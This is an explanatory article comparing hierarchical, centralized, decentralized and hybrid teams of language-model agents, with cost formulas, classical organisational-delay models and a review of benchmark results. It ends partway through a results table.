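# Hierarchy and discussion in teams of language-model agents

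## What is a hierarchy of language-model agents, and what is the alternative?

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs, each running on a large language model, that exchange messages about a shared task. Developers use such teams to write software, search the web and prepare research reports. Most designs borrow from human organisations. In a hierarchy, some agents have authority to assign, check or overrule the work of others. The alternative is a flat team, in which no agent has authority over another and the members reach an answer by discussing it or pooling their findings. Many teams combine the two. A hierarchy can keep work orderly because one agent keeps track of the parts and puts them together. Agents that discuss the work can offer each other second opinions. A team may not get both benefits, since an agent that takes its task and its framing from a leader may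 have little of its own to contribute.

### Agents and the context window

A language model by itself takes in and produces text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot act on anything outside the conversation. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with its own instructions, memory and tools. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of the field, breaks one turn of the loop into steps. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons about it, makes a plan, picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web search, and stores the result.

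Everything the agent uses on a given turn has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Instructions, earlier messages and search results share this space, and a long-running loop keeps adding to them. A larger window helps only up to a point. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which the model recalls what is in the window less accurately as it fills. Part of the cause is the models' architecture, which lets every token attend to every other, so that n tokens form n² pairs. Another part is that training data contains more short sequences than long ones. The decline is gradual, and models remain capable at long contexts, though less precise.

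An agent writing a report on a company merger must read the news and regulators' statements, then both companies' official filings, then material on how the two businesses would fit together. By the third part, its context window already holds a lot of text from the first two. Giving each part to a new agent with an empty window avoids this buildup. According to Anthropic, such an agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, considers these separate windows the key benefit of Anthropic's research system, where each agent had a limit of 200,000 tokens. The lead agent in that system also saves its plan to a separate memory so that the plan isn't lost if its own window overflows.

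Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, give two other reasons for combining agents. Agents can handle subtasks at the same time, which is faster, and each can have specialised instructions. Qi and colleagues add that the instructions for very different jobs start to conflict when one agent has to follow them all. However, an agent must condense what it learns into a message before another agent can use it, which loses some detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss a "coordination tax".

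### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compare five arrangements that cover the common designs. They describe each by its topology, or who can send messages to whom, and its policy for running the team. One of their examples, merger research, illustrates the differences.

A single agent does everything in sequence. In the run that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the agent searched for merger news and got superficial results, examined the filings in little depth, and then spent five more turns exploring too narrowly.

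In an independent team, several agents work in parallel without communicating with each other, and each sends its output to an aggregator. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. If the agent reading the news finds one purchase price and the agent reading the filings finds another, both prices go into the report.

A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Other agents, called workers, carry out the parts and report back. For the merger, one worker covered regulation and news, another covered the filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. The orchestrator wrote up the findings. The workers do not message each other. If the orchestrator notices two different prices, it can send a worker back to check.

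A decentralized team has no orchestrator, and every agent can write to every other. The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. The news agent sees the filings agent's price and the reason for it directly, and the two have to resolve any disagreement themselves. With three agents this takes three links, as many as a star of three workers around an orchestrator. With ten agents the full network needs 45 links, while a star of ten workers needs only ten, which helps explain why designers of large teams so often use a central hub.

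A hybrid team keeps the orchestrator but also lets workers talk to one another, usually within limits. The worker on operations could ask the worker on regulation directly whether the authorities are likely to force the sale of a factory. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a commercial example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead agent can delegate to teammates that work in parallel and coordinate among themselves.

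None of the five is best everywhere. The ranking that Kim and colleagues found changes sharply with the task.

### Two starting points from 2023

Some early teams of agents simulated software companies. In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided a programming job into design, coding and testing, and divided coding and testing further. Two agents, an instructor and an assistant, discuss each subtask until they agree on a solution. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists the roles, which range from a chief executive officer and chiefs of product and technology down to a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester. Only the agreed solutions pass from phase to phase, because the whole conversation would not fit into a context window. A month later, in *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) presented a company with five roles and a fixed procedure. A product manager writes the requirements,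 an architect turns them into a design, a project manager distributes the tasks, engineers write the code and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. These agents exchange documents in set formats instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid the small talk that role-play invites, such as "Great! Have you had lunch?" The documents go into a pool open to every agent, and each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs.

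Debate, the other early approach, did not assign job titles. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues gave the same question to several copies of one model, usually three. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasoning and updated its own, and the cycle could repeat. The copies usually converged. Each worked on the whole question, and none had the final say. In the same month, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) introduced a version with two opposed debaters and a judge over them.

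### Four things the word "hierarchy" runs together

Even these early systems are hard to classify. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classifies ChatDev as a hierarchical architecture and MetaGPT as a "team" architecture, its category for groups of specialists. Qi and colleagues call both systems hybrid because a central procedure constrains agents that otherwise act on their own. Both classifications are defensible because "hierarchy" covers at least four things: who assigns the work, who may talk to whom, who checks the work, and who decides. A system can be hierarchical in one of these respects and flat in another.

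A team's topology specifies only which agents can talk to each other. The independent and centralized teams have the same star topology, with each agent linked to one in the middle. That middle agent sets the tasks and checks the reports in the centralized team, but in the independent team it only joins the reports together and has no authority. Kim and colleagues define a team's policy separately from its topology. The policy specifies whether an orchestrator can override its workers, and it includes the aggregation rule, which is how individual answers become one answer. An orchestrator that must report whatever most of its workers say is at the centre of every conversation but has little control over the outcome.

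A leader, the agent with the final say over the team's answer, can also preside over an open discussion. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*, the debaters speak in turn, and each has the full history of the debate. The judge gives them no subtasks and argues no case of its own. After each round, it decides whether a correct solution has emerged and, if so, ends the debate. If the debate reaches the round limit first, the judge extracts a final answer from the history.

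| Team | Who assigns work | Who may talk to whom | Who checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody during the run | Each agent to the aggregator | Nobody | Nobody; the aggregator joins the outputs |
| Centralized | The orchestrator | The orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, where the policy lets it override |
| ChatDev | A fixed chain of phases, and the instructor in each subtask | Two agents at a time | The reviewer and the tester | The pair, by agreement |
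| MetaGPT | A fixed procedure and the project manager | All agents, through the shared pool | The engineer, by running the code, and the quality-assurance engineer | No single agent; the procedure runs to its end |
| Debate among equals | Nobody; all have the same question | All to all | Every agent | The group, by converging |
| Debate with a judge | Nobody; the prompts set the sides | Both debaters, in turn | The debaters and the judge | The judge |

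ChatDev and MetaGPT control their agents largely through a sequence of steps that human designers wrote in advance, so the agents have a weaker chain of command than their job titles suggest.

Authority is also different from expertise. ChatDev makes its chief executive agent "an active decision-maker on users' demands" just by describing it that way in a prompt, which *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces. ChatDev creates both partners in a dialogue by giving a language model different prompts, and if the underlying model is the same, a higher title brings no extra knowledge. Real differences in expertise come from a stronger model, from tools, or from material that the other agents have not read. For instance, MetaGPT's product manager can search the web, while its engineer can run code. In the merger team, the worker who read the filings knows most about the companies'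 debts. The orchestrator has the widest view of the report, but it has the least first-hand knowledge of any one part because it relies on short summaries.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking* varied the strength of the judge and the debaters separately on a translation task, which professional translators scored from 1 to 5. With a weak model in all three roles, the score was 3.20. A stronger judge raised it to 3.25, while stronger debaters with the weak judge raised it to 3.47. With the stronger model in every role, it reached 3.69. These differences are small and come from 2023 models on a single task, but they fit the idea that the quality of the debaters can matter more than the quality of the judge.

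### What it would mean to keep deliberation

Deliberation means that agents form their own views, exchange reasons and revise before the team decides. An agent's "view" need not be anything mysterious. It is the answer, with reasons, that the agent would give if asked at that moment. A team under a leader still deliberates if four conditions hold:

1. Agents form views before they hear the leader's.
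2. They see one another's reasons.
3. A well-founded minority view can change the result.
4. Agents lower down can correct the leader's own error.

An experimenter can test all of these conditions. Suppose the orchestrator opens the merger job by announcing that the deal looks cheap and asking the workers for details. To test the first condition, the experimenter asks each worker for its assessment with and without that announcement and counts how many shift towards the orchestrator's view. The second condition is easier to test, because the message logs record what each agent received. A strict star fails it unless the orchestrator passes on the workers' reasoning, and not just a verdict such as "the filings look fine".

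The third condition needs a more careful test. Say the filings worker finds a clause that makes the target company's loans fall due as soon as the company changes hands. The other two workers have not read it and rate the deal as sound. A majority vote would rate the deal as sound despite the clause. The test should give one agent decisive evidence and measure how often the team's answer follows that evidence. It also needs a control in which the lone dissenter is confident and wrong, because otherwise a team that gives way to any dissent would pass.

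For the fourth, the experimenter plants a mistake in the orchestrator's plan, such as naming the wrong company as the buyer, and counts how often a worker's objection gets it fixed. An agent that can send messages to the agent above it can't necessarily correct that agent's mistakes. In ChatDev, the assistant can reverse roles before answering and ask the instructor for specifics, such as the exact name of a software component, but this only clarifies the instructions, which may still be wrong. In MetaGPT, the engineer runs its code, compares any failure with the requirements and the design, and retries up to three times. This loop catches the engineer's errors but has no step for correcting a mistaken requirement, because the code is checked against the requirements.

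Removing the leader does not guarantee any of this. Independent agents form their own views but never see each other's reasons. Even in open debate, Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable". If an agent drops a correct answer as soon as two others disagree, the third condition fails even without a leader.

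## How does a layer of control coordinate work, and what does it cost?

An orchestrator coordinates its workers by running a cycle. In the simplest version, r is the maximum number of rounds and k is the number of steps a worker may take in each round:

```
parts = split the task
repeat at most r times:
    briefs  = write one brief for each part
    reports = run one worker per brief, in parallel, up to k steps each
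    add the reports to the orchestrator's context
    gaps    = check the reports against the task and each other
    if there are no gaps: leave the loop
    parts   = plan new work to fill the gaps
answer = combine the reports
```

Information can go missing at every stage.

The way the orchestrator splits a task determines which questions are assigned to a worker. In the merger job, the news and the filings go to different workers. Judging whether the price makes sense given the target's debts requires both, so nobody does it unless the orchestrator assigns the question or takes it up later. A split can also create unnecessary work. Kim and colleagues reproduce a run from a Minecraft planning test in which the task was to craft a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team used three agents, but only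 one did necessary work. Of the other two, one was assigned to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and the other to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

The orchestrator next writes a brief for each worker. A worker starts with an empty context window, so the brief is its only information about the job. If the user cares mainly about layoffs and the orchestrator leaves that out, the operations worker may use its steps on supply chains. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* gives some evidence of how much the instructions matter. Its orchestrator team looked for warning signs in written cases of headaches that might have a dangerous cause. The team performed best on every model tested when its prompts contained clinical guidelines. With prompts that only asked questions, it did not always beat a single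 model that had the guidelines.

Once the workers are running, they can't see each other's progress. If the filings worker discovers that the legal buyer is a subsidiary with a different name, the news worker keeps searching for the parent company until the round ends. The orchestrator also must wait for the slowest worker before it can compare all the reports.

Each worker then condenses its findings into a report. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) separates the action that produces an output from the action that updates an agent's context, for example by summarising, because the two often have different aims. A worker may therefore do good research and still write a poor report. It has to choose what to keep without knowing what the other workers found, so it may leave out a detail from the filings that looks minor but contradicts the news.

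The orchestrator checks these reports, so it can detect two different purchase prices but not a loan clause that the filings worker left out. To find that clause, it would have to open the filings itself, using its own context window to read them. Checks inside the agents have limits too. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), such safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, yet hallucinations remained common.

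If the check finds a gap, the orchestrator plans another round. Kim and colleagues treat the stopping rule as part of a team's policy. The rule may depend on agreement among the agents or on a quality threshold. The policy also determines whether memory persists between rounds. Without that memory, a worker sent back to resolve the two prices must repeat its earlier searches.

The orchestrator finishes by combining reports on research it did not do. Good work at each stage does not guarantee a good final result. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing among possible diseases, and tested teams on 2,400 real cases of abdominal illness. A team built from the best component for each stage gathered information with 85.5% accuracy but reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases. A top-performing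 team with a different combination of components was right in 77.4%. The first team's components may have passed results to each other badly because they were chosen separately.

### Links, calls and reading

A central hub saves more links as the team grows. A star with n workers around a hub has n links, while a full network of n workers has n(n−1)/2. With 100 workers, that is 100 links compared with 4,950.

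Providers charge developers for the text that models read and write, not for links, and every step an agent takes is a call to a model. Kim and colleagues give formulas for how the number of calls grows when n agents each take k steps per round. A centralized team working for r rounds needs on the order of rnk calls by the workers plus r by the orchestrator. A decentralized team needs on the order of dnk calls, where d is the number of debate rounds, plus a fixed number for reaching the final answer. If we treat the formulas as exact counts and set that fixed number to one, three agents taking five steps in each of two rounds make 2 × 3 × 5 + 2 = 32 calls under an orchestrator and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 in a debate.

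The two totals stay close however large the team gets, because the workers make nearly all the calls. The two structures differ in how many messages the agents have to read. In each round of a star, each of the n workers reads one brief and the orchestrator reads n reports, for a total of 2n messages. In a full debate, each agent reads the messages of all n−1 others.

| Workers or debaters | Links: star / full network | Calls over two rounds, five steps each: star / debate | Messages read per round: star / debate |
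|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 3 | 32 / 31 | 6 / 6 |
| 10 | 10 / 45 | 102 / 101 | 20 / 90 |
| 100 | 100 / 4,950 | 1,002 / 1,001 | 200 / 9,900 |

So for a team of three, a star doesn't reduce the number of links, the number of calls or the amount of reading. The number of rounds matters more. Kim and colleagues gave their three workers three steps per round, with up to five rounds under an orchestrator and three rounds in the debates. By the same formulas, the ceiling was 50 calls for the centralized team and 28 for the debate. The measured averages were almost the same, at 27.7 and 26.1 turns, presumably because the orchestrator often stopped early.

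With a hundred agents, a star requires far less reading than a debate. If each report has 1,500 tokens, the middle of the range Anthropic gives for its own agents, the orchestrator in a star reads 150,000 tokens per round. In a debate, each agent reads nearly that much, and the team reads almost 15 million. But even in a star, the reports fill three quarters of a 200,000-token window before the orchestrator starts interpreting them.

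### What another layer adds and removes

Designers can reduce how much the orchestrator reads by putting managers between it and the workers. With 100 workers under 10 managers, each manager reads 10 reports and writes one, so the orchestrator reads 10 reports instead of 100, or 15,000 tokens instead of 150,000. If each manager makes one call per round, the extra layer raises the total for two rounds only from 1,002 calls to 1,022. However, every round takes longer, because the managers have to finish before the orchestrator can begin.

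The larger drawback is that the worker and then the manager now summarise each finding before it reaches the top. For illustration, if each summary kept 80% of what matters, 64% would remain after two summaries, and 51% if a third layer added another.

These losses do more harm to comparisons between findings. Suppose that two workers under different managers find two different purchase prices. Only the top agent can notice the conflict, and only if it receives both prices. If each price has a 64% chance of reaching the top and the losses are independent, both arrive only 41% of the time. With no managers in between, the chance of both arriving would be 64%. A designer can reduce this risk by putting workers whose findings are likely to conflict under the same manager, but must have some idea in advance of where the conflicts will be.

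Managers don't drop details at random when they summarize, so the true figure could be better or worse. A well-briefed manager may keep nearly everything relevant, but one that doesn't know why a detail matters may drop it even when it should have changed the answer. Workers can also save their full reports where the top agent can open them, much as MetaGPT's agents put documents in a shared pool. The top agent can then recover a lost detail if something in the summary prompts it to look.

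### The classical model of delay

Economists studied a similar trade-off in human firms long before language models. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He measured an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it used and how long it took to implement a decision after receiving information.

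Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, assumes that a manager reads one item per unit of time, combines it with a running result and never makes a mistake, and that unread items can pile up without limit. The operations must be associative, meaning that the grouping of the items does not affect the result, as when adding up sales figures or picking the best of many projects. In this model, sending a result takes no time, but the recipient needs one unit to read it. Sharing the work therefore reduces delay but increases the total amount of processing, as Van Zandt (1994) points out in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*.

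*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives formulas for the delay in several designs. In one, P managers process N items. One manager is the boss, and the other P−1 split the items equally and process them in parallel. The boss then reads their results one at a time, so the total delay is N/(P−1) + (P−1). For 240 items and 16 managers, this is 16 + 15 = 31 units, compared with 240 for a manager working alone. Adding subordinates eventually increases the delay. With 60 subordinates, it is 4 + 60 = 64 units, nearly all of it spent waiting for the boss to read. The delay is shortest with about √N subordinates.

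Radner's fastest hierarchy has a delay of N/P + log₂P for N items and P managers. With 240 items and 16 managers, every manager, including the one who will end up on top, first processes 15 items. Half of them then each pass their result to a colleague and are finished. The remaining eight pair off in the same way, then four, then two. The delay is 15 + 4 = 19 units. The total work rises only from 240 operations to 255, since each of the 15 managers below the top passes on one result.

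The top manager in this organisation has four direct subordinates, each at a different level, which is called skip-level reporting. A conventional tree in which every manager has two subordinates takes 36 units with 15 managers, so it is slower than even the single boss. Yet Radner remarked, in a passage Cukrowski quotes, that skip-level reporting does not seem to be widespread in firms.

Adding managers cannot remove the delay entirely. For 1,024 items, the fastest hierarchy takes 11 units of time with either 512 or 1,024 managers. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, point out that when a firm's surroundings keep changing, combining more data makes the result more out of date by the time anyone uses it. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, note that delegation does not always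 reduce delay when data arrive continuously, because a manager cannot read current data while reading a subordinate's report.

Some of this carries over to language-model agents. An orchestrator with too many workers becomes a bottleneck, like Radner's boss, although a model can read many reports in one call and is more likely to run short of context window than of reading time. In Radner's fastest design, every manager starts by processing raw data, while an orchestrator usually waits for its workers. Giving the orchestrator raw data too would be risky because, unlike Radner's managers, it doesn't have unlimited storage, and doing its own research fills the context window it needs for the reports.

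The assumption that partial results lose nothing transfers worst to language-model agents. It holds for addition, where ten subtotals give the exact total, but a summary of ten summaries leaves things out. The model can therefore describe how layers affect speed but not how much information they lose.

Schulte and Grüner relax the assumption that managers never err. Their managers compare projects two at a time and discard the better one with a fixed probability. In Radner's design, more layers then improve the decision. Suppose the best of 16 projects wins any comparison 90% of the time. If one manager compares all 16 in sequence, the best project may have to survive as many as 15 comparisons, and by their formulas it wins overall 46% of the time. With eight managers in Radner's hierarchy, it faces only four comparisons and wins overall 66% of the time.

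This is consistent with the illustration with the summaries, because Schulte and Grüner's managers pass the chosen project upward intact and the next manager can judge it afresh. A team of agents choosing the best of 16 candidate programs could do the same by passing on the whole program. But a team writing a merger report has to compress its material, so each extra layer is another chance to lose information.

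### Separate contexts under a growing workload

Cukrowski derives two conditions for dividing up work in a firm. A single unit's processing time must grow faster than the workload, and the workload must be large enough to justify the extra step of merging the results. Language-model agents are likely to meet the first condition because their recall gets worse as their context window fills. A clinical experiment gives a rough idea of how large the workload must be to meet the second.

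In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) assembled batches of 5 to 80 small tasks. Each task was to provide a research abstract, particular fields from a hospital discharge note, or a drug dose calculation. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch and all the tools. In the other, an orchestrator gave each task to a separate worker with one tool, then merged the replies. The researchers ran four models in both designs and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

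With five tasks, accuracy averaged 90.6% under the orchestrator and 73.1% for the single agent. With eighty tasks, it fell to 65.3% under the orchestrator and 16.6% for the single agent. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, scored 96% in both designs with five tasks. With eighty, it scored 91.4% under the orchestrator, which used separate workers, and 33.9% as a single agent.

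Token use may explain this. With separate workers, GPT-4.1-mini used about 750 tokens per task whether the batch held five tasks or eighty. Working alone, it used 5,000 tokens per task in the small batches and nearly 49,000 in the largest, probably because a single agent rereads everything it has accumulated at each turn. At eighty tasks, the single agent used 65 times as many tokens in total. As Cukrowski's conditions would suggest, the orchestrated team took about three times as long as the single agent on five tasks, but a little over a third as long on eighty.

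Part of the collapse may reflect formatting rather than reasoning, because Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B often failed on large single-agent batches by not returning an answer in the required format. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may handle larger batches. The workers also had one tool each, while the single agent had to choose among several, so separate context windows may not explain the whole difference.

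Savings on this scale also depend on having many unrelated tasks. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* found instead that agent systems used more than ten times the tokens and took more than twice the time, for modest gains in performance.

Klang and colleagues' results are good evidence for giving each task its own context window, but they provide little evidence about the effects of authority. The tasks arrived already separated, and none depended on another, so the orchestrator had nothing to decompose and no conflicting findings to reconcile. A short program that opened a new window for every task might have done about as well. The experiment also did not include a flat team, in which the same workers could consult one another without an orchestrator.

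## Does a hierarchy beat a flat team when models, tools and budget are the same?

Testing what authority adds to a team requires giving the same agents the same task and changing only who is in charge. Several groups have come close to this, but their results conflict. Kim and colleagues found that hierarchical and flat teams each win on some tasks, mostly by small margins. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found large gains for a hierarchy in most of their tests. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) found that flat teams did better almost everywhere. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences other than authority, such as how each team arrives at its final answer.

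### Results on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. They tested nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark.

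Finance Agent has 50 questions that typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each. BrowseComp-Plus requires agents to find and combine information from several websites. In Workbench, agents have 16 tools for office tasks such as managing a calendar and sending email. PlanCraft is the Minecraft planning test. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix reported bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench they do system administration and similar jobs from a command line. The table gives the average success rate in percent, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

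| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | 63.1 (+80.8%) | 60.9 (+74.5%) | 60.4 (+73.1%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | 31.9 (+0.2%) | 34.7 (+9.2%) | modest gain |
| Workbench | 62.9 | 62.1 (−1.2%) | 66.4 (+5.6%) | 62.1 (−1.2%) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8 | 28.2 (−50.3%) | 33.2 (−41.5%) | 34.6 (−39.1%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 50.6 (−3.1%) | 49.4 (−5.4%) | 51.1 (−2.1%) |
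| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 27.8 (−19.2%) | 32.2 (−6.5%) | 29.4 (−14.5%) |

The decentralized and hybrid figures for Terminal-Bench are averages of the scores for individual models.

The centralized team's lead on Finance Agent, which looks bigger in relative terms, is 2.2 percentage points, or about ten more correct answers out of 450 across the nine models. The centralized team also leads narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, but the decentralized team leads on the other four benchmarks by 2.8 to 5.0 points. With equal weight for each benchmark, the decentralized team averages 46.1%, the single agent 45.5% and the centralized team 43.9%.

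Choosing between a team and a single agent mattered far more than choosing among these teams. All three teams scored at least 25 points higher than a single agent on Finance Agent and at least 22 points lower on PlanCraft. Financial questions split easily into parts, such as revenue, costs and market conditions, that agents can research separately. PlanCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft, which takes a short chain of steps that each depend on the last. The stone wall described earlier, for which the orchestrator invented unnecessary work, came from PlanCraft.

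Coordination also explains only part of the gain on Finance Agent. The independent team, with neither discussion nor a leader, improved by 57%, a gain of about 20 points compared with the centralized team's 28. So most of the benefit seems to come from having several agents do research, and an orchestrator or a debate adds a smaller amount. On other tasks, however, the independent team's score fell, by 35% on BrowseComp-Plus and 70% on PlanCraft.

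### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues report that they matched all arrangements for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the centralized team took 27.7 and the hybrid team took 44.3. They report the extra turns as coordination overhead, which was 285% for the centralized team, 263% for the decentralized team and 515% for the hybrid. If each arrangement used 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, the centralized team about 170 and the hybrid team about 110.

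They attribute the losses on PlanCraft to this thinning. An agent there needs most of its tokens to track the inventory and the recipe, which leaves few for messages, and the messages then take tokens away from its reasoning.

Other figures in the same work seem inconsistent with an equal budget. The single agent achieved about three times as much success per 1,000 tokens as the centralized team. Since their overall success rates were close, the centralized team must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the matched budget counts reasoning but not messages between agents. The single agent was also limited to ten steps, while the limits were roughly 50 calls for the centralized team and 28 for the debate.

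The teams therefore probably had a larger budget than the single agent, which makes their poor results on several benchmarks worse than they look. This matters less for comparing a hierarchy with a flat team, because the centralized and decentralized teams took almost the same number of turns and had similar success per 1,000 tokens.

*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) set a stricter standard by giving a single agent and a team with a planner, an executor and a critic the same total number of model calls. After a search procedure had improved both, the team's success rate was only 0.015 higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times the computation, it tied with the single agent at 0.739. The experiment had no flat team, so it can't show whether a different team structure would have done better.

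### What error amplification measures

In their best-known result, Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for the independent team, 7.8 for the decentralized team, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralized team. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed on about 54% of tasks across the six benchmarks, so a team that failed every time would fail only 1.8 times as often.

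These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. Kim and colleagues call this trace-level amplification. They define task-level amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages above give slightly lower ratios of 1.14 for the independent team, 1.03 for the centralized team and 0.99 for the decentralized team.

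The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose one worker on the merger job reads a price in the wrong currency, and a second builds a long calculation on it. If the orchestrator detects the error and has both redo their work, the report is correct but the team has wasted thousands of tokens, which only the trace-level measure counts.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses simple probability to derive a limit on how much failures can grow. Suppose n agents do separate subtasks, and each subtask independently goes wrong with probability p. If a single uncorrected error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is never more than np, so the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent doing one subtask. With three workers the limit is 3, far below 17.2.

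An orchestrator that catches and fixes a share d of the errors reduces each worker's error rate from p to p(1 − d). If each of three workers errs 10% of the time, the team fails 27% of the time unchecked and 7% of the time with an orchestrator that catches three quarters of the errors. The failure rate falls by a factor close to 3.9, the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* treats this ratio as qualitative support for the idea that a checkpoint holds back errors. The support is loose, since the formula is about failures and the two figures are about work.

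Kim and colleagues' counts of each kind of error give more direct evidence. Agents left out something already established in 8.3% of cases in the centralized team (with an orchestrator), 11.2% in the decentralized team (with a debate) and 24.1% in the independent team. Contradictions occurred in 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8% of cases in the same three teams. Numerical errors were equally common in the centralized and decentralized teams, at 18.3%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, occurred in 12.4% of cases in the hybrid team, compared with 1.8% in the centralized team and 3.2% in the decentralized one.

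An orchestrator's checks seem to catch slightly more errors than discussion among peers does, but this did not lead to more successful tasks overall. In a statistical model that accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself did not predict success (p = 0.66).

A hub can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked errors passing between agents and found that they saturated hub-centred teams quickly but built up more slowly in decentralized ones. This is compatible with the lower error rates under an orchestrator, because the orchestrator stops the errors it catches but can pass any it accepts to every worker in the next round of briefs.

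### How much weight the results can bear

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula for predicting success from the model, the task and the team. It explained 37.3% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. Adding all the other variables, including overhead, message frequency, duplicated work and error amplification, raised this by only 1.3 percentage points.

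They say their most robust finding is capability saturation, which means that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The benchmark averages mostly fit this, although the decentralized team gained on Workbench, where the single agent succeeded on 63% of tasks. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The p = 0.004 they cite is for the effect of the single agent's success rate on its own, which shows that teams also do better on tasks a single agent does well on. The saturation claim depends on the interaction between that rate and the number of agents, which has p = 0.105 once the analysis accounts for the similarity between runs on the same benchmark.

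The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench have further weaknesses. To save on computing costs, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each, so the 95% confidence interval for one model in one arrangement is typically about ±20 points. They also say that eight models took these two tests, but they list scores for nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, and their published averages match those calculated from all nine.

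Newer models have since replaced all of those in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues tried three somewhat newer ones on BrowseComp-Plus, and the ranking of centralized and decentralized teams was different each time. GPT-5.2 scored 48% in both, Gemini 3 Pro scored 50% in the decentralized team and 44% in the centralized one, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 40% in the decentralized team and 48% in the centralized one. The prompts were identical throughout, which makes the comparison clean but means that none were tuned to suit a particular structure.

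### Two experiments with opposite results

Wang and colleagues modelled their agents on a company. Their flat team has seven agents: a chief executive, a technology chief, an operations chief, a drafter, a reviewer, a specialist and a "chief solutions officer" who writes the final answer. All seven share one discussion of up to three rounds. In the hierarchy, the same agents work in three layers. The three executives plan the work and decide how many workers it needs. The drafter writes an answer, with help from the reviewer and the specialist if the plan includes them. The solutions officer then puts the answer into the benchmark's required format. A compliance agent checks the format in both teams.

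The flat team and the hierarchy were both tested on three benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. MuSR has multiple-choice questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries. The table lists the flat team's score first and the hierarchy's second.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
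|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.3 / 69.0 | 48.4 / 57.6 | 14.6 / 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 / 63.4 | 31.1 / 63.1 | 28.2 / 44.8 |
| MuSR | 62.5 / 64.8 | 69.0 / 59.5 | 37.4 / 34.0 |

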